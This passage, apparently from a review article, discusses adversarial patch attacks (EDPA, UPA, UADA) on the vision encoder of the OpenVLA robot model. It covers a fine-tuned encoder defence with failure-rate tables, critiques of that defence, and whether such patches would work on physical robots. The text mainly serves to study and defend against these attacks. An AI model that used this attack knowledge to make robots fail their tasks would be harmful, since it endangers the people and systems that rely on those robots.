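$$\min_{\mathcal E}\ \tfrac12\big\|\mathcal E(v)-\mathcal E_{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|_2^2+\tfrac12\big\|\mathcal E(v\oplus\delta)-\mathcal E_{\text{orig}}(v)\big\|_2^2.$$

This resembles FARE, but it uses patches instead of faint noise and adds a separate term for clean images. The encoder is trained on the unfinished patches from every stage of the EDPA search, and the search restarts every 1,000 steps, so the training patches include many different patterns. The rest of OpenVLA stays unchanged.

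| Patch | Failure rate, original encoder | Failure rate, fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| Random | 46.7 | 27.2 |
| EDPA | 100 | 65.8 |
| UPA | 97.4 | 61.4 |
| UADA | 97.4 | 78.3 |

The new encoder recovers 34.2 of the 74.7 points lost to EDPA and loses about 1.5 points on clean images. Its protection varies widely by suite, with a failure rate under EDPA of 39.4% on Spatial but 91.2% on Long, where tasks involve more steps. UADA does the most damage to the model with the new encoder, perhaps because it targets the robot's actions directly.

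Xu and colleagues don't say whether they computed new patches against the fine-tuned encoder. If they reused patches made for the original encoder, an attacker with the new weights could probably do better, as happened with hardened encoders in LVLMs.

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticises the defence for aligning embeddings without stabilising attention, which determines the parts of the image the model focuses on. In Xu and colleagues' own maps for three sample words, the EDPA patch draws attention away from the objects and the arm, while a random patch hardly changes it. However, removing the attention loss from UPA-RFAS barely weakened that attack, so the shift in attention may result from the disturbed features more than from a separate weakness. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) instead proposes altering the model's internal vectors while the robot is running, without retraining,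 and reports that JPEG compression and blurring give limited protection against patches.

### From simulation to a physical robot

Xu and colleagues used a patch because an attacker could place one in the real world, but they tested it only by pasting it into simulated images. If a robot has two cameras, a real sticker would appear in both views from different angles, or in only one. They acknowledge that they could not match the two views of one patch.

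Later work has not settled whether attacks on embeddings work against physical robots. The "physical" results for UPA-RFAS come from patches computed on real photographs but tested in LIBERO simulations. Pang and colleagues varied the angle, brightness and contrast of their patches during the search, which should help a printed copy work, but they tested on simulated and recorded images and list the lack of tests on physical robots as a limitation. Wang et al. report tests in physical environments, but their attacks target the robot's actions and require access to the whole model.
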